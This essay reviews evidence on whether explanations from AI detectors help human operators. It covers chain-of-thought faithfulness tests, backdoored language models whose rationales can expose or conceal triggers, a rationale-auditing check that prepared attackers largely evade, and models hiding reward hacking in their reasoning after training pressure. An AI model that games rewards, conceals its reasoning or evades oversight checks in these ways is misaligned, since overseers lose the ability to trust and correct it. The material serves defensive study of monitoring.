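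Explanations of a detector's general behaviour can also teach people things that explanations of single verdicts do not. In an experiment with detectors of fake hotel reviews, online workers tried to predict the detectors' verdicts and to edit reviews to lower a detector's confidence in its original verdict. They saw explanations only during practice, so the test measured what they had learned. For a simple detector that added up a weight for each word, people who had seen the weights were better at editing than people who had seen no explanation.

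The second detector was a neural network, and popular explanations of its individual verdicts did not help people edit reviews. The researchers then trained a simple word-weight model to imitate the network. When people saw the words with the most weight in this model overall, they could edit reviews effectively. Their edits worked on the network itself, which suggests that the simple model captured some of the network's behavior. But the workers were learning how the detector behaved, not deciding whether a review was fake, and Fok and Weld list two studies in which highlighted words did not enable people working with a fake-review detector to outperform whichever of the two did better alone.

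Explanations may help more when people also find out whether their decisions were right, which many experiments don't tell them. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) checked whether the 74 papers analysed by Vaccaro and colleagues gave participants the right answer after each decision. Only ten did. When people had explanations but no feedback, they and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31 standard deviations. With both explanations and feedback, they did better by 0.30, although the range of uncertainty includes zero. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

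A person who learns the outcome can discover, for example, that a detector tends to be wrong when it highlights the edge of an image. Without feedback, they have no way to learn what that highlight means. This could explain why clinicians who saw a biased model only three times gained so little from its heatmaps. But none of the ten papers compared people with and without feedback in the same experiment, so other differences between the studies could be responsible. The result for explanations with feedback also rests on only 24 of the 370 measured effects.

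Two of the six medical studies that tested safety had positive results, and both changed how clinicians interacted with the AI. One used "frictional" AI, which is meant to discourage quick agreement, and the other used "judicial" explanations, which present opposing arguments. In both, the explanation prompted clinicians to consider whether the AI's verdict might be wrong. Asking operators for their own judgement before they see the AI's may help for a similar reason. Fok and Weld note that people who see an explanation first tend to anchor on it.

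These approaches take time, and feedback also requires knowing whether the alarm was real. Analysts usually find this out for alarms they escalate, but may never find out for alarms they dismiss unless the organisation later investigates a sample of those and reports the results back. Without such checks, analysts can learn which explanations accompany false alarms, but not which ones accompany the intrusions they wrongly dismissed.

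## Detectors that explain themselves in words

A large language model can classify an event and explain its decision in the same reply. Any analyst can read that explanation, whereas heatmaps and feature rankings take practice to interpret. In *When Explanations Betray Backdoors*, Liu and Zou (2026) consider such detectors suited to work where categories change faster than anyone can retrain an ordinary classifier and where reviewers want to see the text behind each decision, such as moderating online posts. They don't suggest replacing ordinary classifiers in stable, high-volume work.

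### Verdict first or reasoning first

Suppose a security centre gives a language model the alarm about the user who logged in from Seattle and Moscow within 1.75 hours, and asks it to answer "escalate" or "dismiss" and explain why. The model picks each token of its reply using probabilities that depend on the alarm and everything it has written so far, so text can influence only what comes after it.

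If the model writes the verdict first, the probability of its whole reply is

P(verdict | alarm) × P(rationale | alarm, verdict)

The first factor does not include the rationale, so the rationale cannot have influenced the verdict. The second factor includes the verdict, so the model writes a rationale to fit it. The model might follow "escalate" with a sentence saying that nobody can travel so fast, but it could follow "dismiss" just as fluently with one about mobile devices and cloud servers. Either rationale may happen to describe what drove the verdict, but the procedure does not ensure this.

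If the model writes its reasons first, the probability is

P(reasoning | alarm) × P(verdict | alarm, reasoning)

Now the reasoning can influence the verdict. Researchers call such text a chain of thought, and developers train "reasoning models" to write a long one before they answer. But the alarm still appears in the second factor, so the model can reach its verdict directly from the alarm and make little use of the reasoning. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. A detail of the alarm can also sway the verdict without appearing in the text.

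Sometimes a separate language model explains the detector's verdict. It receives the alarm and the verdict but not the detector's calculations, so unless it is also given attributions, it can only suggest plausible reasons. A model that explains its own verdict may also be doing little more than suggesting plausible reasons. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on such self-explanations, considers them unlikely to reflect genuine introspection.

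### Planting a hint

The most common test of faithfulness changes the input and checks whether the text mentions the change. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint presumably caused the switch, and a faithful text should mention it. The measure is

faithfulness rate = switched answers whose text mentions the hint / all switched answers

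A tester could do the same with the login alarm by adding a note that a senior analyst thinks it is harmless. If the verdict then changes from "escalate" to "dismiss" but the explanation mentions only cloud servers, it has left out the note that changed the verdict.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran this test on 12 reasoning models that anyone can download. Each model answered 498 exam questions without a hint and with each of six kinds of hint, such as an answer suggested by the user or one contained in metadata. The hints changed 10,276 answers, or about 29% of the answers given with a hint. The models' faithfulness rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. In 2025, Chen and colleagues had found rates of 25% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1 with the same kinds of hint. Young found that a model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did.

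The type of hint also mattered. Models mentioned hints that appealed to consistency only 35.5% of the time, and the user's suggestions 53.9% of the time. Young also describes an experiment with logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 mentioned 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. This suggests that explanations may not reveal shortcuts, because a shortcut usually points to the right answer, as a helpful hint does.

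Operators may see less of a model's reasoning than the researchers did. A keyword count found mentions of the hint in the models' reasoning in about 87.5% of cases, but in the answers that followed in only about 28.6%. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and then suppress it. A simpler explanation is that the answer is a short summary that leaves most things out. Either way, an analyst who sees only the answer will usually not learn about the hint. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) explains why developers might withhold the full reasoning from customers: competitors could train their own models on it, and it sometimes contains dangerous information.

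These rates allow a rough estimate of how much reassurance an analyst should take from a text that mentions nothing suspicious. Suppose the analyst is 95% confident that no irrelevant note has swayed a verdict. If a model that wasn't swayed never mentions such a note, the likelihood ratio is 1 / (1 − faithfulness rate):

| Text the analyst reads | Hints mentioned | Likelihood ratio | Confidence after reading |
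|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning of the best model | 89.9% | 9.9 | 99.5% |
| Reasoning of the worst model | 39.7% | 1.7 | 96.9% |
| Final answers, all models | 28.6% | 1.4 | 96.4% |

The figures come from exam questions, so a detector's could be quite different. They also depend on the method used to decide what counts as a mention. Young applied three scoring methods to the same 10,276 cases, and the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For the user's suggestions, two of the methods agreed barely more often than chance. *From Plausible to Actionable* points out that a language model can answer the same question differently on different runs, so a changed answer isn't always due to the hint. Young reduced this variation by turning off the random choice of tokens, but testers of a detector that uses random choice would need to run each case several times.

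### Tests without a planted hint

A hint test only shows whether the text mentions a cue that the tester thought to plant. According to *Would this change your answer?* (2026), Arcuschin and colleagues found unfaithful reasoning without planting cues. They looked for contradictions, such as a model answering "yes" both when asked whether X is greater than Y and when asked whether Y is greater than X. The model can give a sensible-looking argument each time, and only someone who sees both replies will notice the problem.

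Other tests alter the reasoning instead of the question. Lanham and colleagues cut a model's reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it, then checked whether the answer changed. If the answer stays the same, the model probably didn't need that part of the reasoning. The results varied widely between tasks, so a model may rely on its reasoning for one kind of alarm but not for another. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) also describes methods that remove the knowledge behind one reasoning step from a model, or that compare the text with the model's internal activity. Both require access to the model's internals, which customers rarely have.

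*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) uses a test that is closer to what an operator needs. An observer sees a model's answer, with or without its explanation, and predicts how the model will answer a slightly different question. A faithful explanation should make the predictions more accurate. The paper concludes that language models' explanations help predict their behaviour.

This is good evidence that the explanations are informative. But explanations can improve predictions on average and still omit a rare, important cue. They may also improve predictions by teaching the observer about the subject, even if they misdescribe the model. *Would this change your answer?* reports cases in which the reasoning contained nothing false, yet nobody could have predicted the model's choice from it.

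### Reasoning that the model needs

Written reasoning is most informative when a model can't do the task without it. A language model performs a limited amount of computation for each token. If a task takes more steps than this allows, the model has to write down intermediate results and use them later, as a person does with long division on paper. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites two studies that found reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well. The text could still omit a cue that influenced one of the steps, but it is unlikely to have been made up afterwards.

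A detector's written reasoning is probably more trustworthy for complicated cases than for simple ones, because the model is more likely to need it to reach an answer. A model may recognise an ordinary port scan before it writes anything. But it may have to work through the logs in writing to connect a stolen password on one computer with an unusual download on another three days later, and an analyst can follow those steps and look up the log entries.

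*CoT Monitoring* (OpenAI, 2025) tested how much a model's written reasoning reveals. A frontier reasoning model being trained on programming tasks sometimes turned to reward hacking, exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. The researchers asked a second language model to flag these cases. It did much better when it could read the first model's reasoning than when it saw only the actions and outputs. The first model often stated outright in its reasoning that it planned to cheat.

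This result is compatible with the low rates in the hint tests. A monitor that looks for misconduct over a long task needs only one revealing sentence, whereas a hint test checks whether the text mentions one particular influence on one answer. Davies and Bearman describe a more recent example, which they call the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident, involving unsanctioned activity by AI agents. OpenAI said that monitoring the agents' reasoning would probably have caught it, but the monitor was not running.

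The advantage may not last, because newer models can do more without writing out their reasoning. Davies and Bearman report that OpenAI found a "substantial decrease" in how well people can monitor GPT-6 Astra through its reasoning, compared with earlier models. It can also do a much wider range of tasks without any written reasoning. Google considers Gemini 4 Argon's reasoning harder to monitor than that of past models, though still legible, informative and free of spontaneous attempts to obscure it. Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models.

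These assessments rest largely on the companies' own private tests, which outsiders cannot easily repeat. Davies and Bearman want developers to report whether outsiders can see the reasoning, whether people can read it, whether it is faithful, how much harmful behaviour a monitor misses, and how much the reasoning adds to what the monitor learns from actions alone. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published some but not all of this information. A security centre that upgrades its detector to a newer model therefore can't assume the written reasoning is as informative as before, even if the verdicts have improved.

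### A penalty that reached the reasoning

Training can also make reasoning less faithful. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for reward hacking, meant to improve a model's behaviour, was accidentally applied to its written reasoning as well. The share of reward hacks left out of the reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end.

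Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Features typical of reward hacking became 26% more common in the model's solutions, while words related to it became 61% less common in the text. Anyone tracking the problem by counting those words would have concluded that it had shrunk by more than half, when it had grown. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, every 100 hacks at the start became 126 by the end, and the number that the reasoning didn't mention rose from about 11 to about 46.

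In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model mentioned reward hacking about as often at the end as at the start. This is fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the change. The run was small and not part of any production model, so the exact percentages may not apply to other models. Google cites the episode to illustrate why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

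A company that sells a detector could create the same problem with good intentions. If analysts rate the detector's rationales and the company trains the model to earn higher ratings, the model learns to write rationales that analysts like. If a rationale showed that the detector relied on the source address, analysts would rate it poorly, and the easiest way to raise the rating is to leave the address out of the rationale.

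Avoiding this kind of training may not be enough. Young reports that some models in Chen and colleagues' work learned to exploit hints for reward during training, yet mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

### Rationales from models with a backdoor

An attacker who trains a backdoor into a language model usually cares only about its verdicts. If the trigger forces a verdict that the input doesn't support, the model has to justify it anyway, and its explanation may reveal the backdoor. Ge, Li and colleagues (2024) tested this in *When Backdoors Speak*, using language models with planted backdoors. One task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The triggers were a word, a sentence or a type of sentence structure, and they produced the attacker's verdict at least 95% of the time.

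The researchers gave each model its own verdict followed by "because" and had it complete the sentence, so these rationales came after the verdict. They collected five rationales for each of 100 ordinary and 100 triggered inputs, and had GPT-4o rate them from 1 to 5. For film reviews with the word trigger, the average ratings were these:

| | Ordinary reviews | Reviews with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
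| Clarity | 4.07 | 2.16 |
| Relevance | 4.48 | 2.01 |
| Coherence | 4.06 | 1.90 |

Human raters reached a similar conclusion. The five rationales for a triggered review also varied more than those for an ordinary review. In about 17% of triggered cases, the rationale attributed the verdict to the trigger, for instance by calling a meaningless string of symbols a positive word.

But 17% is low for a fault that decided nearly all of these verdicts. Some of the other rationales were reasonable. According to one, a review that called a film "bleak and desperate" was positive because the film sounded impactful and thought-provoking. An analyst who saw only that sentence would have had little reason to suspect a backdoor.

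The low ratings may also reflect the models' wrong verdicts, which are hard to justify whatever caused them. The models classified almost all of the ordinary film reviews correctly and almost all of the triggered ones wrongly. A fairer test would compare rationales for triggered inputs with rationales for the models' ordinary mistakes. If both were equally poor, analysts could still use the rationales to catch errors, but a poor rationale would be little evidence of sabotage.

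### Auditing rationales with software

Liu and Zou turned the idea into an automatic check that needs neither the trigger nor access to the model's internals. They call it Groundedness Drift. It measures how closely the wording of a rationale matches the input:

D = 1 − max(W, C)

W is the share of the rationale's meaningful words that also occur in the input. C measures the similarity between the rationale and the input clause it most resembles, with more weight on rare words. D is near 0 when the rationale closely follows the input and near 1 when the rationale could have been about anything.

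The check works in three steps:

1. The auditor asks the detector for a verdict and a short rationale on 256 inputs known to be harmless, and calculates D for each.
2. For each verdict, the auditor sets a threshold that about 5% of these harmless inputs exceed.
3. The auditor calculates D for every new input and sends those above the threshold to a person for review.

The researchers tested this on two language models, five classification tasks and four kinds of backdoor. In 37 of the 40 combinations, fewer than 2% of triggered inputs both received the attacker's verdict and passed the check. The worst rate was 50.3%, for one kind of backdoor in a model that sorted news articles by topic. The rate for the same backdoor in the other model was only 1%, so the failure seems to depend on how a particular model writes its rationales. The check wrongly flagged at most 3.7% of harmless inputs.

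These results are far better than what people achieved with pictures of possible triggers in the tests by Casper and colleagues. The task was easier in one respect, though, because every attack the check had to catch came with an input that contained the trigger. The method also partly solves the problem that nobody reads explanations of events that raise no alarm, because software can check the rationales for all of these events, including intrusions that a backdoor made the detector label harmless.

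Base rates still limit what an organisation can do with the flags. If 100 of every million inputs contain a trigger, and the check catches 99 of them and wrongly flags 3% of the other inputs, reviewers get about 30,000 false flags. Only about one flag in 300 is real, so the check is more useful for clearing inputs than for proving an attack.

It also measures how well a rationale is grounded in the input, which is different from faithfulness. A rationale that correctly named the trigger as the reason for the verdict would look well grounded, because the trigger is in the input. These backdoors are detectable because the attacker trained the model to produce a certain verdict and ignored its rationales.

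An attacker who plans for the check can defeat it. Liu and Zou trained backdoors on the news articles that controlled both the verdict and a plausible rationale. Between 69% and 92% of these attacks got through, even with a looser limit that allowed 10% of harmless inputs to be flagged. Before, passing the check was strong evidence that an input was clean, with a likelihood ratio of nearly 50 if 97% of clean inputs and 2% of triggered ones pass. Against the prepared attacker, the ratio falls to about 1, so passing is almost no evidence that an input is clean.

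A second check caught more of the attacks. It has the detector quote the passages that support its verdict, then classify those passages alone, the input without them, and separate parts of the input. If the verdict rests on a hidden trigger, these answers may contradict it. With the same limit on false flags, between 46% and 63% of the attacks still got through, and the extra questions take time and computing power. The check also relies on the suspect model both to select the evidence and to judge it. Liu and Zou conclude that explanations are "useful traces, not certificates".

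### Fluent text and trust

An operator usually reads one rationale and decides how much to believe it, while software can compare thousands with a known standard. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) studied how people judge such texts. They gave 205 people 40 exam questions each, on subjects from medicine to mathematics. Each question came with an AI's answer and an explanation of two to five sentences. Ten of the answers were right and 30 were wrong. A language model had written an explanation for whichever answer it was assigned, right or wrong, much as a detector that writes its verdict first then explains that verdict.

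Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and chose the main reason for their rating. In about 65% of cases they chose the explanation, whether the answer was right or wrong. The average ratings were these:

| | Wrong answers | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 4.38 | 4.75 |
| Relied mainly on the explanation | 4.53 | 4.59 |
| Relied mainly on their own knowledge | 4.47 | 5.76 |
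| Easy questions | 3.69 | 4.98 |

When people relied on the explanation, they trusted wrong answers about as much as right ones, and the difference was not statistically significant. They told the two apart well on easy questions, but on hard ones they trusted wrong answers slightly more, by about 0.2 points. They also trusted wrong answers more in biology and medicine (5.10, versus 4.76 for right answers), but much less in mathematics (3.95 versus 4.98).

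The figures for people who relied on the explanation probably come mostly from people who did not know the answer, because those who knew it would have given that as their reason. People who did not know the answer would have trouble telling right answers from wrong ones with any explanation, or with none. The study had no group that saw answers alone, so it can't show that the explanations made wrong answers more believable. It does show that a fluent explanation was no substitute for knowledge of the subject, which fits Fok and Weld's argument that an explanation helps when a person can use it to check the answer.

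The experiment also measured stated trust rather than reliance, and no participant had to act on an answer or face consequences for a mistake. The questions were general, and the participants came from a US university and an online marketplace for small tasks, so few if any resembled an analyst who handles alarms every day. An expert might do better on routine cases, as participants did on easy questions, but could do no better than anyone else on difficult cases, where an analyst most wants help. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that professionals may respond differently and suggest testing them at their actual work.

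One small study did test a detector's verdicts with and without explanations. In the master's thesis *Assessing the trustworthiness and acceptability of explanations for machine learning*, Aziz (2026) had eight people rate a hate-speech detector's verdicts on 100 texts, each shown alone and with explanations from a GPT model. They trusted the explained verdicts more, by roughly half a standard deviation or more. But they hardly distinguished right verdicts from wrong ones, trusting the wrong ones 96% to 98% as much.

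Some explanations also used SHAP scores, which estimate how much each word affected the detector's output. Participants rated these explanations as more faithful, by about 0.17 points on a five-point scale, but were no better at recognising which explanations were faithful. Their ratings had almost no correlation (below 0.03) with the thesis's measure of faithfulness, which compared explanations with words that people had marked as hateful. A detector may rely on other words, so the low correlation does not show whether participants could recognise the detector's real reasons.

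## Explanations in security centres, hospitals and police work

People who handle alarms for a living have information that participants in an experiment usually lack, from logs, colleagues and knowledge of their own organisation. They also have long queues, and some have managers who count how many cases they close. The extra information and the workload both affect how much use they can make of an explanation.

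### From alert to decision

Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 people who worked in SOCs and interviewed 21 in seven centres, most of them in the UK. An alert took much the same path in each centre:

1. Security tools, such as intrusion detectors, send out alerts.
2. A central system combines the alerts with logs and other data, and raises an alarm when they match a pattern that the analysts have defined.
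3. An analyst compares the alarm with what they know about the network and the organisation.
4. The analyst dismisses the alarm or passes it on to a senior colleague or, if the centre works for other companies, to the customer.

Nearly half of the people surveyed received fewer than 5,000 alerts a day. Those who received more than 100,000 worked in centres with fewer than 20 analysts. If these analysts split the alerts evenly and read them all in an eight-hour shift, they would have less than six seconds for each one. Combining alerts into alarms makes the queue manageable but still leaves little time to study an explanation.

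The 99% in the paper's title is one analyst's estimate of the share of alarms that are false. Most of these were benign triggers rather than mistakes by the tools. One customer apparently sold furniture called a "drop table", which is also a database command that attackers use, so every sale set off an alarm. An explanation that highlighted those two words would be faithful, and it would look convincing to an analyst who didn't know what the customer sold.

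Analysts resolved alarms like this with information from outside the detector. One team worked out that a burst of connections to another company was harmless because the customer had just bought that company. Another eventually learned that strange traffic came from a new security tool nobody had told them about. Analysts also used network diagrams, customers' working hours and security blogs.

The analysts still wanted explanations. Some commercial tools gave only a one-sentence description of an alarm, and their suppliers kept the detection logic secret. Analysts then had to inspect the raw network traffic, which they could not do if it was encrypted. One analyst said that he could not have "high respect" for a tool that came without reasons for its alarms. Only two of the 20 people surveyed used tools based on machine learning, so these complaints were largely about rules that people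 had written, some of them simple, but that suppliers would not let analysts read.

### What practitioners want to know

Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues interviewed 18 security practitioners about machine learning in 2021 and 2022 for *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have*. Only two were working as analysts, while seven were managers, so the answers may not reflect the views of people who handle alarms. The researchers described four kinds of explanation: highlighted features, similar examples, the detector's confidence, and past events involving the same file or address. Between 14 and 16 participants initially thought each kind would be helpful.

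Their reasons varied. Ten wanted to check whether the model was right, and nine wanted to understand the security event itself. Highlighted features could help with both, but nobody mentioned confidence scores as a way to understand an event. One manager compared machine-learning alarms to a car's "check engine" light, which shows that something is wrong but not what to do about it. He wanted to know who was attacking, why, and which addresses to block. He also warned that recommending actions is riskier than explaining an alarm, because a wrong recommendation could make matters worse.

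One engineer described how similar examples could reveal missed attacks. If the detector flagged traffic that it had let through two weeks earlier, he would investigate the earlier traffic too. This could catch intrusions that the detector missed before its developers improved it, but it would not help with a backdoor that lets the same attack through every time.

Participants worried that explanations might create more work, or that a wrong one might lead an analyst to dismiss a real attack. Only four considered resistance to attackers important when choosing a tool, which suggests that few of them would consider sabotage when reading an explanation. A researcher said that showing evidence makes a detector's results "more convincing" to customers, and a manager wanted to be able to withhold parts of an explanation to protect trade secrets. Both commercial aims are understandable, but they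 give the supplier more control over what the operator sees.

These interviews recorded opinions about explanations, whereas *An Assessment of the Usability of Machine Learning Based Tools* (2020) observed analysts at work. The US Navy helped with the study, in which six of its analysts used two tools on a large, isolated test network. The analysts had no clear idea how the tools produced their scores, so they mistrusted or misused the tools. Their performance did not correlate with their education or experience. But with six people, only a correlation above about 0.8 would be statistically significant, so experience may still matter a great deal.

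### Newer alert assistants

More recent studies include many more security staff, but most of the evidence is still self-reported. *Too Much to Trust?* (Rastogi, Pant and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 248 people and interviews with 24. Participants were consistently willing to accept a less accurate system's outputs if the explanations seemed relevant and backed by evidence. The study asked about their attitudes and did not measure how much they relied on such systems.

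This preference could be sensible if analysts can check the evidence and catch the extra errors themselves. If they can't, a supplier could gain unwarranted trust for a worse detector by improving its explanations. Rastogi and colleagues recommend short summaries for the analysts who sort incoming alarms and more detail for the specialists who investigate them later. Short summaries save the first group time but give them less to check. Rastogi and colleagues also warn that less senior analysts might put blind faith in an authoritative explanation they don't fully understand.

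*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2025) came closer to measuring reliance. Twelve security analysts and 12 graduate students each sorted 16 simulated alerts with an AI assistant, which gave four kinds of explanation, each for four of the alerts. The software recorded how often participants changed their initial decision after reading the explanation.

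| | Confidence display | Text rationale | Counterfactual | Confidence and rationale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 65% | 71% | 78% | 82% |
| Time per alert (seconds) | 18.4 | 16.7 | 21.2 | 19.1 |
| Mental workload (0 to 100) | 37.5 | 42.1 | 58.3 | 49.6 |
| Trust score (0 to 100) | 54.2 | 62.7 | 71.4 | 77.9 |
| Decisions changed | 12% | 18% | 19% | 23% |

The type of explanation clearly affected accuracy. The counterfactuals, some with sliders for testing changes, led to better decisions than text alone but took longer and were more tiring. Participants read the text rationales quickly, and novices sometimes accepted them uncritically.

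No group worked without explanations, so the experiment cannot show that any of the four was better than none. The results also don't separate cases where the AI was right from cases where it was wrong, so the share of changed decisions can't show whether people became better at rejecting bad advice. Rajhans, who works for the security company Palo Alto Networks, calls the results preliminary because the sample was small.

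A bank's analysts have used written explanations on real alerts. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a system for finding money mules, people whose accounts criminals use to move stolen money. It combines a detector with attributions and a language model that turns them into a short narrative. Three full-time analysts used the system for a month, during which 89% of alerts were worth pursuing, compared with 61% before. The number of alerts rose from 211 to 302 a month, while false alarms fell from about 82 to about 33.

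The analysts said that the narratives reduced their mental effort and pointed out warning signs they did not usually monitor. But the bank introduced the whole system at once, so a better detector could explain the entire improvement. If the analysts who read the narratives also decided which alerts were worth pursuing, a persuasive narrative could raise the measured success rate without making the detector any more accurate. Neither the success rate nor the analysts' comments show how often they accepted a false alarm.

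Expert approval is similarly limited as evidence. In *Explainable AI for Intrusion Detection Systems*, Durojaye and Naiseh asked nine experts to evaluate LIME explanations from an intrusion detector with over 99% accuracy, and the experts' views varied. *Evaluating explainable AI for deep learning-based network intrusion detection system alert classification* treated a close match between the attributions and the features that SOC analysts considered important as validation of the explanation methods, but the match shows only that the explanations were plausible.

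### From 61% to 94%

Bouke, Sayeed and colleagues (2026) report in *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* that rule-based explanations raised the rate at which analysts validated alerts from 61% to 94%. They cite Mahbooba, Timilsina and colleagues (2021), *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) to Enhance Trust Management in Intrusion Detection Systems*, for this result. If correct, it would be strong evidence that explanations help analysts.

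That paper does not support the claim. Mahbooba and colleagues trained a decision tree on a 1999 collection of simulated network attacks, ranked its features, wrote out some of its rules and compared its accuracy with that of two other kinds of model. They argued that people would find the rules easy to understand and trust, but did not test this. Their experiments involved no analysts and did not measure alert validation. The origin of the two percentages is unclear.

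One of the rules shows that an analyst could understand a rule fully and still be badly misled by its percentage. It labels traffic malicious if a computer receives at least 80 connections within two seconds and the connection has a certain status, and the paper gives such traffic a 97% chance of being malicious. But the tree's rules classified about half of the training records as malicious. If half of the training records really were attacks, the 97% corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 32. Where only 2 events in 100,000 are intrusions, as in Axelsson's example, the same rule would be right about once in 1,500 alarms.

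When Bouke and colleagues trained detectors on different parts of the same data, SHAP ranked the features similarly each time, with correlations of 0.84 to 0.94. But detectors using the same features caught only 8% of attacks when the researchers replayed a later day's traffic, and none from two types of attack missing from the training data. Analysts could not have foreseen either failure from the consistency of the explanations.

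### Choosing where to patrol

Police forces in several countries use software to predict where crime is likely. Mehrotra, Gadiraju and colleagues (2025), in *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system*, tested explanations of a hypothetical AI's crime predictions with 12 retired Dutch police officers and 180 people without police experience. In each of eight rounds, participants read investigation notes and chose a place to patrol. They then saw the AI's choice and made a final decision. Some saw only the choice, while others also saw an explanation in text, pictures or both.

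No type of explanation improved participants' ability to follow the AI when it was right and reject it when it was wrong. The officers who saw both text and pictures reported more trust than the other officers (61 compared with 41 on a scale from −100 to 100), but they did not make better decisions. With only 12 officers divided among four groups, the difference in trust could easily be due to chance. Among the other participants, the type of explanation did not significantly affect trust, although they found explanations with pictures more useful than no explanation.

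The title quotes a participant but gives a misleading impression of the group. Before the experiment, the officers rated their willingness to trust predictive policing systems at an average of 7.2 out of 10. A few objected strongly, including one who considered it fundamentally wrong to use AI for this purpose. Because most of the officers did not distrust predictive policing systems to begin with, the study is weak evidence about whether explanations can repair trust in a system that people consider biased.

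Its design also limited what explanations could achieve. The researchers decided in advance when the notes and the AI would be right. The notes also told participants whether they had much experience in the area:

| | Rounds | Notes right | AI right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much experience in the area | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Little experience in the area | 4 | 1 | 2 |

Someone who followed the notes in familiar areas and the AI elsewhere would have been right in six of the eight rounds. On average, the officers were right in four and the other participants in three. The AI was right in half of the rounds where its data were good and half of those where its data were poor, so an explanation that accurately reported data quality could not have helped participants decide when to follow the AI. They could have done better by considering their own experience.

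Participants' comments also suggest why the explanations had little effect. Half of the officers said they reasoned for themselves before looking at the AI's recommendation. Twelve of the other participants said that when an explanation was hard to follow, they accepted the AI's answer because checking it was too much work. This is the opposite of the intended effect, since confusion ought to make people more cautious.

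In real police work, officers would also have trouble learning from their mistakes. To know whether a prediction was right, they would need complete information about crime in every area, including the ones they did not patrol. Patrols affect which crimes the police record, so a biased system can produce data that seem to confirm its predictions.

Hospitals are better able to check a diagnosis, because a biopsy or the course of the illness often shows later whether it was right. But doctors may still not use explanations when they make the diagnosis. In the study that Ud Din and colleagues reviewed, emergency doctors kept to their own diagnoses, perhaps rightly, since they could also examine the patients. Biased models did mislead clinicians in Jabbour's randomised study, but those clinicians had no patient to examine.

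### What the rules expect of operators

Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act requires suppliers of "high-risk" systems to make them transparent enough that the organisations using them can interpret the output and use it appropriately. Suppliers must also provide instructions that cover the system's accuracy, its known risks and, where applicable, its ability to explain its output. The Act doesn't prescribe a method such as SHAP or require an explanation to pass a test of faithfulness.

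Article 14 concerns the people who oversee the system. The supplier must design it so that they can, as far as is appropriate:

- understand its abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly, using any interpretation tools available
- disregard or override the output
- stop the system

The Act originally applied these articles to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, and to those in regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2027. EU institutions have since moved to postpone the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Under the later timetable, neither group has to comply as of December 2026.

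Many of the detectors in these studies may never have to meet the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The high-risk category includes safety components of critical infrastructure, such as electricity and water supplies, but a recital of the Act excludes components used only for cybersecurity. The entry on credit scoring excludes systems that detect financial fraud. The entries on policing mainly concern predictions about people, so they may not cover software that only selects places to patrol. Medical detectors are the most clearly covered, since many of them need outside approval as medical devices.

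Official guidance is based on similar assumptions about operators. In 2024, regulators in the United States, Canada and the UK recommended that suppliers of medical devices tell users about a device's performance, its limitations and, where possible, its logic. US law exempts some software for doctors from regulation as a medical device if doctors can independently review the basis for its recommendations and do not have to rely primarily on them. The exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images. In December 2025, security agencies from several countries issued joint guidance on AI in the systems that control industrial equipment in critical infrastructure. They called for human oversight and for fail-safes in case the AI goes wrong.

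The US condition comes closest to Fok and Weld's idea that an explanation should help people check an answer. A doctor can compare a recommendation with a patient's test results and the medical guidelines behind it, but a heatmap doesn't allow this kind of check.

The field studies raise doubts about several of the abilities in Article 14. The Navy analysts did not understand how their tools arrived at a score, so they would have found it hard to recognise a malfunction. Better instructions might have helped them. Awareness of automation bias seems less likely to be enough, because in the policing experiment the participants who accepted the AI's answer to save effort knew they were doing so, and needed a quicker way to check it.

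Operators also need the authority to override a detector, and they need to be able to do it without putting themselves at risk. Some of the analysts Alahmadi and colleagues interviewed worked for outside contractors and could only notify the customer. They tended to pass on doubtful alarms because they feared fines or looking incompetent if they missed an attack. An explanation could convince such an analyst that an alarm was false without changing what the analyst did.

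The Act partly addresses this by requiring organisations to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. But Articles 13 and 14 do not require anyone to measure how often they catch a faulty output. A hospital could give its radiologists heatmaps, clear instructions and the power to overrule a detector without finding out whether the radiologists can tell when the detector is wrong.

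## Checks that can support trust when explanations cannot

Operators can seldom tell from an explanation alone whether a detector is working properly. Organisations have other ways to find out, and most of them work even if the explanations are unfaithful. Each finds some faults and misses others:

| Check | What goes in | What comes out | What it can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
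| Changing a feature | An event and an altered copy | The change in score | Misleading explanations, suspected shortcuts | Shortcuts and triggers nobody suspects |
| Independent data | Labelled cases from elsewhere | Error rates | Ordinary errors, shortcuts that fail elsewhere | Backdoors, shortcuts that work everywhere |
| Planted faults | Known faults mixed into normal work | The share that operators catch | Operators who accept faulty outputs | Failure to catch other kinds of fault |
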